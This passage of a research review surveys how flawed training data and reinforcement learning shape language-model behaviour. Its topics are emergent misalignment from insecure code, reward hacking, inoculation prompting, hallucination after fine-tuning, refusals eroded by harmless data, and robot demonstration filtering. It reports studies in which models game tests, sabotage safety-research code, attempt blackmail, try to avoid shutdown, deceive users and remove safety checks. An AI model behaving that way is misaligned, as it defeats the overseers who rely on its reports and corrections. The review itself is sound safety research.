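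To find out which happens in practice, researchers would need to measure a model's vulnerability rate before and after reinforcement learning on functional tests alone. Recent work has focused instead on adding security to the training signal. *Learning to Generate Secure Code via Token-Level Rewards* (2026) describes a method that rewards security in individual pieces of code. It also measures how often programs are both correct and secure, so a model can't score well with safe code that doesn't work.

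Developers can make a model's code more secure without retraining the model. *SecureForge* (2026) describes an automated search for tasks on which a model writes code that passes its tests but contains security weaknesses. The developers used those tasks to improve the model's instructions, and the model then more often wrote code that was both secure and correct, including on tasks taken from real coding sessions.

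### Insecure code and unrelated answers

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code containing a vulnerability that the user hadn't asked for and the assistant didn't mention. They then asked the model questions unrelated to code, such as how to make a quick buck or what it would wish for. About 20% of its answers were misaligned, meaning they were hostile to people or promoted something harmful. GPT-4.1, a later model, gave such answers about half the time.

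This is amplification in breadth, because none of the examples contained a hostile answer to a general question. It happened during imitation, without any reward. The examples came from a language model, and the researchers had adapted them from an earlier project on models with hidden triggers.

Two control datasets helped isolate the cause. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure code but changed the requests, so that the user asked for vulnerable code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. Neither dataset made the models broadly misaligned. Since the second control trained the model on the same insecure code, the code alone can't explain the effect.

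Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) later gave the controls a harder test in *Conditional misalignment*. They changed the general questions to resemble the training examples, for instance by adding that the user was preparing materials for a class.

| Model | Code in the training data | Misaligned answers to plain questions | When the prompt resembles the training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Insecure, not requested | 20% | 65% |
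| GPT-4o | Insecure, requested for a legitimate purpose | Near zero | 0.3–0.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | Insecure, requested for a legitimate purpose | Near zero | 7.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | Secure | Near zero | Near zero |

The legitimate purpose almost completely protected GPT-4o but only partly protected GPT-4.1, whose misalignment reappeared when a question reminded it of the training data.

The size of the effect also depends on how developers train the model. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, fine-tuned a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters on the same insecure code in two ways. Of all the model's answers, 3.4% were misaligned when they trained only the small set of parameters that LoRA adds, compared with 0.3% when they updated every parameter. LoRA needs less computing power, so developers with limited resources are more likely to use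 it. Updating every parameter isn't a general safeguard, though, because it produced misaligned answers more than 20% of the time when the training data was openly harmful medical advice.

### How closely the data resemble human code

The assistant in this dataset leaves a vulnerability in every piece of code it writes, which human programmers don't do. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tested something closer to real data in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 vulnerable functions that people had written for real software, choosing the ones that GPT-4o judged most insecure. The functions came without requests, so GPT-4o wrote those.

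Within five to ten training steps on human data, models could become slightly incoherent, and some of their rambling answers counted as misaligned. When Wang and colleagues considered only models that were still coherent, fewer than 1% of the answers were misaligned. Secure human code had almost the same effect as vulnerable code. The incoherence decreased when GPT-4o lightly rewrote some of the human datasets before training, so it may have come from training the model on text unlike its own. The result suggests that ordinary vulnerabilities in human code don't make a model hostile, but excluding incoherent models limited how long the training could run. Wang and colleagues don't rule out an effect from more plainly malicious human data.

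Ordinary data also contain a lower share of bad examples. Wang and colleagues mixed secure and insecure code written by GPT-4o in datasets of 6,000 examples. Mild misalignment appeared when 75% of the code was insecure, while for health advice it appeared when 25% of the examples were bad.

A smaller share of insecure code can still have an effect that standard questions don't detect. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and harmless chat answers. Even with 90% insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of the model's answers to plain questions were misaligned. But when it was told to answer as a Python string, 22.3% of its answers were misaligned with only 20% insecure code in the training data, and 25.0% with 90%.

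These two experiments used different harmless examples, which matters when comparing them with ordinary data. In Dubiński and colleagues' mixture, all the code was insecure and all the chat was harmless, so anything that looked like code was a reliable sign of bad behaviour. In public repositories, secure and insecure code look much alike.

Dubiński and colleagues also built a dataset in which the harmful and harmless examples took the same form. GPT-4.1 wrote thousands of recipes, and those for fish dishes contained a poisonous ingredient. After training on a mixture with 20% poisonous recipes, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when a user said they were bored on a fishing trip. A developer who didn't know about the fish recipes would have no reason to test the model with questions about fishing.

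### When the cheats are minor

In *School of Reward Hacks* (2025), Taylor and colleagues tested whether training models on harmless cheats could have a similar effect to training them on insecure code, which is dangerous in itself. They fine-tuned models on more than a thousand short exchanges in which an assistant exploited the way its work would be graded. Many of the tasks had nothing to do with computers. For example, if a user said they would judge a poem by how many rhyming words it contained, an assistant could cheat by stuffing it with rhymes.

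The models also gamed new tasks. They preferred graders who knew less about the subject, and when they could write their own reward function, they wrote one that gave them a high score. GPT-4.1 also became misaligned in unrelated ways, such as describing how it would rule as a dictator and trying to avoid being shut down, though not every model did.

Wang and colleagues got a milder result with cheats in programming. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 synthetic answers that altered or skipped tests, or returned the expected results without computing them. It gave no misaligned answers on their main evaluation, which used a stricter definition than the original study. Compared with a model trained on honest answers, however, it more often:

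- claimed to have answered questions that needed tools it didn't have
- removed safety checks from a system when they got in the way of its task
- made up facts about events after the end of its training data.

A developer who checked only whether the model was hostile would have missed all three. The kind of cheating may partly explain why this model was less misaligned than the one trained on *School of Reward Hacks*, but the models and the tests also differed.

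Some evidence also suggests that models represent cheating and dishonesty in related ways internally. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) identifies a direction in a model's internal activity associated with cheating. When the researchers pushed the activity in that direction while the model wrote short stories, it became less honest and lied more. Pushing the other way made it more honest, but the effect was smaller. Corrections developed on coding tasks also reduced cheating on 400 ordinary-language examples from *School of Reward Hacks*. Training on minor cheats might therefore make a model more dishonest in general.

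### Cheating learned during reinforcement learning

*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., 2025) examines what happens when a model learns to cheat by practising. The researchers, at Anthropic, used coding tasks from the company's own training that had loopholes in their tests. They told models about the loopholes, either in the prompt or through earlier training on artificial documents, but gave them no examples of cheating to imitate. Reinforcement learning then rewarded any program that passed the tests, even if it cheated.

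The models learned to cheat on tests, and then misbehaved in settings that had no tests. They reasoned about harmful goals, cooperated with malicious users and pretended to be better behaved than they were. When the researchers asked one model to work on code for their own safety research, it tried to sabotage the work about 12% of the time. Safety training on ordinary conversations removed the misalignment in evaluations that resembled chat, but up to 70% of it remained in some evaluations where the model acted as an agent.

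In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) reproduced the main effect on Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta. They used 103 programming problems whose tests contained deliberate errors, so a correct program would fail. The prompt described ways to cheat, such as ending the program before the tests ran. By the end of training, the models that learned to cheat did so almost every time.

One of the evaluations told the model that a company was about to install a system for detecting misaligned AI, and gave it information it could use for blackmail to stop the installation. In another, the model worked for a trading firm and could gain influence by framing a colleague for breaking the law. The misalignment scores rose as the models began to cheat. They didn't rise in runs where the model never learned to cheat, and they were also lower for models trained on a version of the tasks with the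 loopholes closed, so reinforcement learning alone wasn't the cause.

Other models cheat without this wider change. Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120b learned to cheat often during reinforcement learning on a varied set of coding tasks with loopholes, but showed almost no new misalignment elsewhere. Nobody had told them about the loopholes in advance, which may have affected the result. Both became broadly misaligned when researchers fine-tuned them on insecure code instead. Wang and colleagues also examined a version of o3-mini that had learned to fool its tests about 80% of the time. It gave no misaligned answers on their main evaluation, but deceived users and sabotaged oversight more often than a version trained with a stricter grader.

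### A character or a habit?

One explanation is that the model infers what kind of assistant would have written its training examples, and then behaves like that assistant. A language model learns to imitate many kinds of people and fictional characters from its original training text. An assistant that slips vulnerabilities into code without being asked is probably malicious, and a malicious assistant would also give hostile answers to other questions. But a helpful assistant would write the same code if the user asked for it for a class.

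A calculation with invented numbers makes this more precise. Suppose a malicious assistant leaves a vulnerability in 90% of its programs and a merely careless one in 18%. Each vulnerable program then multiplies the odds that the author is malicious by

$$\frac{P(\text{vulnerable} \mid \text{malicious})}{P(\text{vulnerable} \mid \text{careless})} = \frac{0.90}{0.18} = 5$$

If the odds started at one in a million, nine vulnerable programs would raise them to about two to one. When the user asks for the vulnerability, both kinds of assistant supply it, so the ratio is 1 and the odds stay the same however many examples there are.

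The same numbers may explain why a few mistakes among good code do less damage. Each secure program divides the odds of malice by 0.82/0.10, or about 8, so about 57% of the programs would have to be vulnerable for the evidence to favour malice overall. A well-meaning assistant would give harmful health advice perhaps 1% of the time, which lowers the threshold for health advice to about 34%. Wang and colleagues similarly found that misalignment appeared at a higher share of bad examples for code than for health advice. Training doesn't literally carry out this calculation, and a model could also learn to write insecure code without adopting any character.

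Drake and Eberstadt suggest that a model sometimes adopts a malicious character it has already learned because doing so quickly makes the training examples more probable. LoRA has little capacity to learn a more specific rule, whereas updating every parameter makes it easier for the model to learn the insecure code directly.

Wang and colleagues found more direct evidence for characters inside GPT-4o. They used a second network to split the model's internal activity into about two million features, then looked for those that became more active after fine-tuning on bad data. The feature that most strongly controlled misalignment responds to quotations from morally questionable characters, so they called it the "toxic persona" feature. Increasing its activity made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and reducing it made the misaligned models behave better. After training on datasets with only 5%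 bad examples, the feature was already more active, though the misalignment score was still zero. It was not very active after training on human vulnerabilities, which suggests that GPT-4o didn't treat those as signs of a malicious author.

Reinforcement learning can produce the same change without bad demonstrations. Wang and colleagues rewarded versions of o3-mini for giving wrong answers, and many became broadly misaligned. A "bad boy" persona appeared in the written reasoning of some. A reward carries much less information than a worked example, so the misaligned persona was probably already available in the model.

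The other explanation is that the model learns a general habit of gaming scores. This fits Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120b, which cheated on some unfamiliar tasks but otherwise behaved much as before. It also fits the models that learned from *School of Reward Hacks* to look for lenient graders. It explains less well why a model would write fantasies about dictatorship in a conversation with no score to game.

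The two explanations are compatible. The legitimate-purpose control is strong evidence that context matters when the data contain insecure code, but it doesn't show that every cheat makes a model adopt a malicious character. A cheating model might learn only a set of tricks, especially if its training data include many examples of other agents that cheat on tests but are otherwise harmless.

### When a habit stays with its prompt

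Whichever explanation is right, a habit learned under one prompt may or may not appear under others. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) propose that every prompt partly draws on the model's default character, the helpful assistant it plays unless told otherwise. A habit therefore spreads everywhere if training changes this shared character, but tends to stay with the training prompt if that prompt calls up a very different character.

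To test this, they fine-tuned two small models on four behaviours, including reward hacking and a harmless habit of mentioning goblins. They trained each behaviour under 15 different prompts, which gave 120 fine-tuned models, and measured how much more often it occurred under its training prompt than under the others. The further a prompt's internal representation was from the default before training, the more the behaviour was limited to that prompt. The correlation averaged 0.72 for a Qwen model and 0.59 for a Llama model.

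The researchers also tested cause and effect by first training a model to respond to a "playful" prompt as it would by default, then teaching it reward hacking under that prompt. Without the first step, the model cheated 18.5 percentage points more under the playful prompt than under other prompts. With the first step, the difference was about zero, so the cheating had spread to the other prompts.

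Developers often fine-tune models with a generic prompt that describes a helpful assistant. By this account, flawed examples are most likely to affect a model's wider behaviour under that kind of prompt.

### Calling the cheat acceptable

If a model becomes misaligned because it takes cheating as a sign of bad character, telling it that cheating is allowed should reduce the misalignment. Inoculation prompting puts this permission in each training prompt. MacDiarmid and colleagues report that it reduced the wider misalignment by 75 to 90%, although the models still learned to cheat. Jose and Stastny told their model that its only goal was to pass the tests and that cheating counted as aligned behaviour in this case. The model cheated, but its misalignment scores were very similar to those of models that had never learned to cheat. Both results support the character explanation, because a simple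 habit of cheating should spread whether or not cheating is allowed.

The protection isn't reliable across models. Jose and Stastny note that Golechha and colleagues ran a similar experiment on other open models and found no measurable benefit.

Jose and Stastny also tried to change the model's view of cheating before reinforcement learning began. They trained it on about 56,000 documents in which a Claude model described reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find and fix weaknesses. The training seemed to work, as the model spoke well of reward hacking, defended this view in debates and judged its own cheating more favourably.

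Reinforcement learning then made this model more misaligned than the one that had never seen the documents. On a combined score where higher is worse, its four runs ranged from 0.37 to 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for five runs without the documents. It also learned to cheat sooner. Some misalignment had already appeared in the blackmail scenario before reinforcement learning.

The documents could create new associations. Jose and Stastny used about 19,000 documents to link reward hacking with a preference for judging actions by their consequences, and models that learned to cheat went on to judge ethical questions that way. They suspect that the other documents failed because the model already associated reward hacking with bad behaviour, and those documents may have strengthened the link by mentioning the two together. They tested only one model and one set of tasks, and a larger or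 more specific set of documents might work better. The experiment does show that a model's stated opinion of cheating is a poor predictor of how learning to cheat will change its behaviour.

As with the inoculated coding cheats, the right prompt can bring the misalignment back. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code with a prompt describing it as a malicious, evil assistant. The fine-tuned model behaved well with no prompt, but gave misaligned answers when told to be direct and honest. The same instruction had no such effect on the original model. In *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, inoculated Qwen models gave misaligned answers 1.2% of the time with no prompt and 48.1% with the training prompt, though that prompt is also a direct request for bad behaviour.

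An invented word doesn't fully solve this. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) used one to mark the context in which bad behaviour belonged, but telling the model that it was in "quarantine", without the invented word, still raised its misalignment score from 0.21 to 0.51.

Inoculation may work better in reinforcement learning than in fine-tuning on somebody else's answers, for two reasons. First, the model learns from its own attempts. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give false answers to trivia questions under an inoculation prompt. When they later repeated the prompt, the model gave misaligned answers 21.6% of the time if another model had written the training examples, and 11.6% of the time if GPT-4.1 had written them itself. Second, the model often writes out its reasoning, which can include an innocent explanation for what it is doing. For DeepSeek-V3.1,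 the rate was 3.1% after training on examples with their reasoning, compared with 6.3% when the researchers removed the reasoning from the same examples.

Zhao and colleagues added a KL penalty for changing a chosen reference character during reinforcement learning. This approach doesn't depend on persuading the model that cheating is acceptable. The penalty reduced reward hacking from 42 to 55% of attempts to at most 0.2% under every prompt they tested, and the model kept its gains in accuracy.

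## Human-written answers that teach a model to guess or to drop its refusals

Human-written demonstrations can worsen a language model's behavior even when every answer is correct and every request is harmless. The answers may include facts the model hasn't learned, and training on them may make it more likely to guess. Training on ordinary helpful answers can also weaken the effect of earlier training to refuse dangerous requests. Most of the experiments here therefore measure a side effect of fine-tuning rather than a habit copied from the demonstrations. The few that include an improvement stage all concern guessing.

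### Answers beyond the model's knowledge

Several researchers, including OpenAI co-founder John Schulman, suspected that fine-tuning could encourage language models to hallucinate, or make confident false statements. If a demonstration correctly places the town of Benedict in Hubbard County, but the model has never learned this, fine-tuning trains the model to assert something it has no basis for.

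Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested this on PaLM 2-S, a Google model. They used short questions and answers built from Wikidata, a public database of facts, so nobody wrote the demonstrations one by one. Before fine-tuning, they asked the model each question with ten different prompts. For each prompt they recorded its most probable answer and 16 answers sampled at random, which gave four categories:

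| Category | The model's answers before fine-tuning | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|
| Highly known | Most probable answer right with every prompt | 24% |
| Maybe known | Most probable answer right with some prompts | 23% |
| Weakly known | Most probable answer never right, but a sampled answer sometimes was | 17% |
| Unknown | Never right | 36% |

They then fine-tuned the model on datasets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts. The test questions covered other facts, so the model had to rely on what it had learned before fine-tuning.

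The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. The unknown examples did almost no harm if the researchers stopped training when accuracy on held-out questions peaked, after 5 to 10 passes through the data. They did a lot of harm after 50 passes, when the model had memorised everything. A model trained only on unknown facts scored 37.5% at the early stop and 25.8% after 50 passes. Between those two points, its accuracy on facts it had known well before this training fell from 95.6% to 55.8%.

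A simple formula fitted to all the runs describes the effect:

$$\text{accuracy} \approx 36.9 + 7.3\,k - 8.3\,u$$

Here $k$ and $u$ are the known and unknown examples the model has learned so far, as fractions of the dataset. If half the dataset is unknown, learning that half should lower accuracy by about 4.2 points. The accuracy of a model trained on such a dataset did fall from 43.0% at the early stop to 38.8% after 50 passes. Accuracy also fell on kinds of questions that the training data didn't include. For example, learning where unfamiliar places are could make the model worse at saying who founded a company.

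### Copying or forgetting?

Gekhman and colleagues thought the model was probably learning a habit of answering without knowing the answer. A later experiment points to a different main cause. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) reproduced the effect on Qwen and Llama models, using 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts. Accuracy on other well-known facts peaked at 93%, then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the unknown facts. When the model trained only on known facts, accuracy stayed at about 96%.

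To find the cause, they taught a model which countries some invented places were in. Some places had names pieced together from real ones, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had labels such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned both kinds perfectly. But with a million new facts, the realistic names lowered its accuracy on real places by 39 points, while the labels lowered it by at most four. Names of intermediate similarity to real ones caused intermediate drops. These results count against the explanation that the model was simply learning to answer whether or not it knew, because then both kinds should have done the same damage.

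Kaplan and colleagues explain this with a simple model of memory. One training step on a new fact changes the model's score for a given answer to an old question by roughly

$$\Delta s = \eta\, A\, \rho$$

where $\eta$ is the size of the step, $A$ is how strongly the step favours that answer, and $\rho$ is the similarity between the model's internal representations of the two subjects. Teaching the model that Bergadena is in Greece therefore also pushes it a little towards placing Milan in Greece. This is forgetting, and it would happen even if the demonstrator had never sounded confident.

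However, the test counted only questions that the model could answer before fine-tuning, and a copied habit of confident answering would show up mainly on questions it never could answer. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) reports that Kang and colleagues (2024) found that, on those questions, a fine-tuned model's responses imitate the ones paired with unfamiliar questions in its training data. Of these results, this one comes closest to showing that a model inherits the habit from its demonstrations. To establish this fully, researchers would have to compare how often the model answers questions beyond its knowledge with how often its demonstrations answered questions beyond the model's knowledge.

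If models copy the form of such answers, changing the form should help. Gekhman and colleagues took a dataset in which the model didn't know half the answers and replaced each of those answers with "I don't know". When they stopped training early, the model answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. Across all questions, wrong answers fell from 57% to about 22%, while right answers fell only from 43% to 36%. Longer training no longer made the model's answers less accurate.

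Kaplan and colleagues tested two remedies for the forgetting. The first, self-distillation, penalizes the model for moving away from an earlier copy of itself, much like the KL penalty in reinforcement learning. It cut the forgetting from about 15 points to about two, and the model still learned nearly all the new facts. The second updates only the network's attention layers, which keeps the model from learning new facts but still teaches it the format of the task. Both also worked on Alpaca, a popular set of general instructions whose answers came from an OpenAI model. With ordinary fine-tuning on 15,000 Alpaca examples, factual accuracy fell 7.4 points from its peak, compared with 1.7 for self-distillation and 0.9 for training only the attention layers.

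### Why right-or-wrong scoring favours a guess

Models also guess without any fine-tuning. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) show in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that we should expect errors even if the original training text contains none. For instance, if 20% of the birthdays in that text appear only once, a model trained only on that text should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

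An improvement stage could correct this, but the usual scoring encourages it. Suppose a model has a probability $p$ of being right, a right answer earns one point, a wrong one costs $c$ points, and "I don't know" earns nothing. The average score for a guess is

$$p - c\,(1-p)$$

If a correct answer scores 1 and "I don't know" scores 0, a guess at 20% confidence scores 0.2 on average when wrong answers carry no penalty, so guessing is better. With a penalty of 1, the guess averages 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, and "I don't know" is better. To make answering worthwhile only above a confidence of $t$, the penalty has to be $t/(1-t)$, which is 1 for a threshold of 50%, 3 for 75% and 9 for 90%. (Kalai and colleagues print 2 for the 75% threshold, which doesn't match their formula.) They propose stating the threshold in each question, so that a model can base its decision to guess on it. Of the ten popular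 benchmarks they reviewed, nine gave no credit for "I don't know".

Their argument concerns scoring, and they didn't train a model to test it, but the formulas given earlier suggest what training would do. Suppose a model that is 20% confident guesses 10% of the time, otherwise says it doesn't know, and can't learn which guesses are right. With no penalty for errors, the reweighting formula raises its guessing rate to 45% at $\beta = 0.1$ and to 86% at $\beta = 0.05$. With a penalty of 1, the rate falls to about 0.03%, even at $\beta = 0.1$.

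Retraining a model on its successes discourages admissions of ignorance even more. If only correct answers pass the filter, a single round removes every "I don't know" from the training data.

Having people rate the answers doesn't necessarily solve this. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points out that raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, so a reward model trained on their choices can also reward made-up answers.

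### What reinforcement learning did to "I don't know"

Song, Shi and Zhao (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, trained four models with PPO on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. They then gave the models questions with no answer, such as problems with a key number missing, and told them to say "I don't know" if they didn't know. All four models said "I don't know" less often than before training, and some almost never said it.

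In a second version, the researchers replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones, on which only "I don't know" earned the reward. OpenAI's o3-mini had made these by altering solvable problems. The table shows how often each model said "I don't know" to unanswerable questions afterwards:

| Model | Maths, ordinary training | Maths, 10% unanswerable | General facts, ordinary training | General facts, 10% unanswerable |
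|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% | 81% | 1% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% | 85% | 9% | 99% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% | 79% | 1% | 70% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% | 4% | 16% | 35% |

The habit carried over from mathematics to general facts, although the smallest model barely recovered it on mathematics. Accuracy on solvable problems fell, usually by five points or less. It fell by as much as ten points on one contest, but that test had only 40 problems.

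Song and colleagues applied reinforcement learning to existing models, but they didn't measure whether the models had inherited a habit from demonstrations or whether the training made it worse. They didn't examine how often the demonstrations used to train those models contained guesses. In the ordinary version, every problem had an answer, so a model could never be rewarded for admitting ignorance. Reinforcement learning could therefore have removed that behavior whatever the demonstrations were like.

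Developers can also give "I don't know" some credit on every question. If a correct answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0.3 and a wrong answer earns nothing, a model should answer only when it is more than 30% confident. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that moderate credit reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of accuracy, particularly in larger models.

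Better demonstrations can prepare a model for such a reward. *Abstain-R1* (2026) first fine-tuned a small Qwen model on a roughly even mix of answerable and unanswerable questions, with responses written by DeepSeek-V3. For the unanswerable questions, DeepSeek-V3 declined to guess, then asked for the missing information or said what was missing. The model could therefore already produce some responses of this kind when reinforcement learning began, and the reward could strengthen them.

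### Harmless data that weakens refusals

Developers train chat models to refuse requests for help with things like malware or fraud. Businesses often fine-tune those models for their own purposes. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) tested how fine-tuning on harmless data affects these refusals. They fine-tuned two models for a single pass through popular datasets, then gave them 330 harmful requests. GPT-4 scored the harmfulness of each response from 1 to 5, and the figures below show the share that scored 5, the most harmful.

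| Dataset | Who wrote the answers | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama-2-7b-Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolly | People, employees of the software company Databricks | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |
| Alpaca | A model | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| LLaVA-Instruct (questions about images) | A model | Not tested | 0% → 18.8% |

Human-written answers weakened the refusals somewhat less than Alpaca's did, but the datasets differ in many other ways. Training with larger steps or smaller batches generally weakened the refusals more. The effect is narrower than the misalignment that training on insecure code produced, because a model that has lost its refusals is only doing what users ask.

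He, Xia and Henderson (2024), in *What is in Your Safe Data?*, looked for the examples responsible. They excluded harmful requests and explicit refusals from Alpaca and Dolly, then scored every remaining example $z$ by

$$\langle g(z),\, g_{\text{harm}}\rangle - \langle g(z),\, g_{\text{safe}}\rangle$$

Here $g(z)$ is the gradient, which describes how training on the example would change the model. The other two terms are the average gradients for a few harmful answers and for refusals of the same requests. A high score means that the example changes the model much as a harmful answer would. They also tried a simpler method, which picked the examples whose internal representations were closest to those of harmful answers. Llama-2-7B-Chat, which fulfilled none of the 520 harmful requests at first, gave these results after training on 100 Alpaca examples:

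| The 100 examples | Harmful requests fulfilled |
|---|---|
| Random | 13.0% |
| Closest to harmful answers, by representation | 71.0% |
| Highest gradient score | 66.5% |
| Lowest gradient score | 3.8% |
| Lists only | 39.4% |
| Mathematics only | 56.3% |
| The random examples, rewritten as lists | 55.5% |

For comparison, 100 openly harmful examples gave 65.8%. In Dolly, random examples gave 8.2% and the highest-scoring ones 53.3%.

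The random examples did four times as much damage when rewritten as lists, though both versions were equally helpful. The damage therefore can't be explained only by the model copying its demonstrators' willingness to help and extending it to new requests, which would be amplification in breadth. He and colleagues suggest that the first few words matter most. A refusal tends to open with "I'm sorry", and training on lists may make the model open with "1." instead and then carry on with the answer.

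### Why the refusals break, and how to restore them

In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) repeated the test on newer models. After five passes through 100 random Alpaca examples, Llama 3.1 8B fulfilled 75% of harmful requests, up from 6%, and Qwen2.5-7B fulfilled 64%, up from 7%. Training on Dolly examples had a similar effect. Choosing the examples least like harmful ones helped less than He and colleagues had found, and Llama still fulfilled over 52% of the requests. The two studies used different models, requests and judges, so their percentages aren't directly comparable, but developers evidently can't rely on removing a few bad examples.

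*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) describes how other researchers have traced the fragility to safety training that affects only the first words of a response, or only a small share of the parameters. The fine-tuned model could apparently still detect harmful requests. Guo and colleagues found that its signal for refusing grew through the layers as before, but its signal for complying had become stronger. When they copied the final layer's activity from the original model into the fine-tuned one as it began its response, they restored 97% of the original preference for refusing.

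This makes the damage easy to repair. Fine-tuning on ten example refusals brought harmful responses back to 0% after the 100-example runs, and 50 were enough after the 5,000-example runs. Forcing responses to begin with "I'm sorry" also helped and required no retraining. It cut harmful responses from 60% to 2% in one Llama model that had received extra safety training.

Qi and colleagues had less success when they mixed safety examples into the Alpaca data. Adding 250 examples cut GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful responses from 31.8% to 21.8%, and adding 1,000 did not lower it further. Timing may explain part of the difference, since Guo and colleagues added their examples after the harmless data, so no later training on such data could undo the effect.

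Prevention is harder to judge. Using LoRA instead of updating every parameter kept Llama's rate of harmful responses to 2% after 100 examples, but the rate reached 45% after 5,000. By then, the model's score on a standard knowledge test had fallen by only about three points. Updating every parameter lowered the score by 14 points after just 100 examples. A drop that large should alert a developer, who could miss the LoRA model's loss of safety without testing its refusals. *RefusalGuard* (2026) introduces a fine-tuning method designed to protect the parts of the model that produce refusals. In models trained on school mathematics, the method preserved safety much better than ordinary LoRA, with competitive accuracy.

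All of these refusal experiments measure a side effect of fine-tuning, and none adds reinforcement learning afterwards. Reinforcement learning that scored only helpfulness on ordinary tasks would not reward the model for refusing again.

### What studies of data quality leave out

Developers often hope to avoid such problems by using a small set of excellent examples instead of a large mixed one. The best-known evidence comes from Zhou and colleagues (2023), who fine-tuned a model on only 1,000 carefully chosen pairs of instructions and responses. Jiang and colleagues summarise the result as comparable to that of much larger models. That result concerns how well the model follows instructions, and doesn't show how often it guesses or what happens to refusals it has already learned.

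The experiments on refusals suggest that neither a dataset's size nor its ordinary quality reliably predicts how much it will weaken a model's refusals. In He and colleagues' tests, training on the full Alpaca dataset led to 34.6% harmful responses, more than training on 100 random examples but about half as many as training on the worst 100. The full set had one pass of training and the small sets had five, so this isn't a clean comparison of size. 100 random examples from GSM8K, a well-regarded set of school mathematics problems, led to 41% harmful responses, more than Alpaca. The 100 GSM8K examples with the lowest gradient scores led to 19%, and the model did nearly as well at mathematics, so developers can select examples for safety without losing much of the skill.

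Whether an answer teaches a model to guess also depends on what that model already knows. An accurate, well-written answer may contain facts that one model knows and another doesn't, and a reviewer who checks only the text can't tell. Gekhman and colleagues got 43.6% accuracy from training on maybe-known facts and 40.5% from highly known ones, because practice on maybe-known facts helped the model recall others like them. They report that the developers of Llama 3 took up this line of work and matched their fine-tuning examples to what the model had already learned.

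## Learning from flawed demonstrations without copying the flaw

Removing the cheats worked best in Countdown-Code, and removing damaging recordings made robot arms much safer. In both cases, software could identify the bad examples. Most developers have no such software, and human graders can overlook a habit that nearly everybody shares, as Tesla's graders may have done with rolling stops. Researchers have therefore looked for methods that need only limited information, such as a few labelled failures or a small set of bad examples. Some methods change the data before imitation, while others act during imitation, during the improvement stage or when the finished robot is running. All the tests described here used real or simulated robots, or simulated vehicles.

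### Scoring demonstrations by the failures they cause

A recording can show a completed task and still teach a policy something that later makes it fail. To find such recordings, Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *CUPID*, work backwards from the policy's own attempts:

1. Train a policy on all the demonstrations, let it make 25 attempts on a real robot or 100 in simulation, and label each attempt a success or a failure.
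2. For every action in those attempts, estimate how much each demonstration made the policy more likely to take it.
3. Add up the estimates for each demonstration, counting successes as positive and failures as negative.
4. Remove the demonstrations with the lowest scores and train again.

The estimates come from an influence function, which predicts how a trained model would change if one training example counted slightly more. The score of a demonstration $\xi$ is

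$$\Psi(\xi) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\Big[\frac{R(\tau)}{H}\sum_{(s',a')\in\tau}\;\sum_{(s,a)\in\xi}\psi\big((s',a'),(s,a)\big)\Big]$$

Here $\tau$ is an attempt of $H$ steps, $R(\tau)$ is 1 for a success and −1 for a failure, and $\psi$ is the influence of one demonstrated action on one attempted action. Suppose a policy fails 60% of the time, and a demonstration's average influence per step is 0.3 in the failed attempts and 0.1 in the successful ones. The demonstration's score is 0.4 × 0.1 − 0.6 × 0.3 = −0.14, so it is a candidate for removal even though the demonstrator completed the task.

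In one test, a robot had to tuck a recycling bin under a shelf-like receptacle. In two thirds of the demonstrations, the demonstrator slid the bin into place, and in the rest they picked it up first. The researchers then changed how the weight was distributed inside the bin, which made sliding unreliable. The original policy always slid the bin and always failed. Policies trained on demonstrations filtered or selected with CUPID succeeded in 84% to 88% of attempts, although CUPID was not given labels showing which method each demonstration used.

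In another test, the policy had to pull a book off a shelf. It often pulled the book out horizontally when another was stacked on top, and the upper book fell. The test had a white background, and horizontal pulls were more common in recordings with that background. CUPID raised the success rate from 44% to 84% by removing many of the recordings that showed horizontal pulls against a white background.

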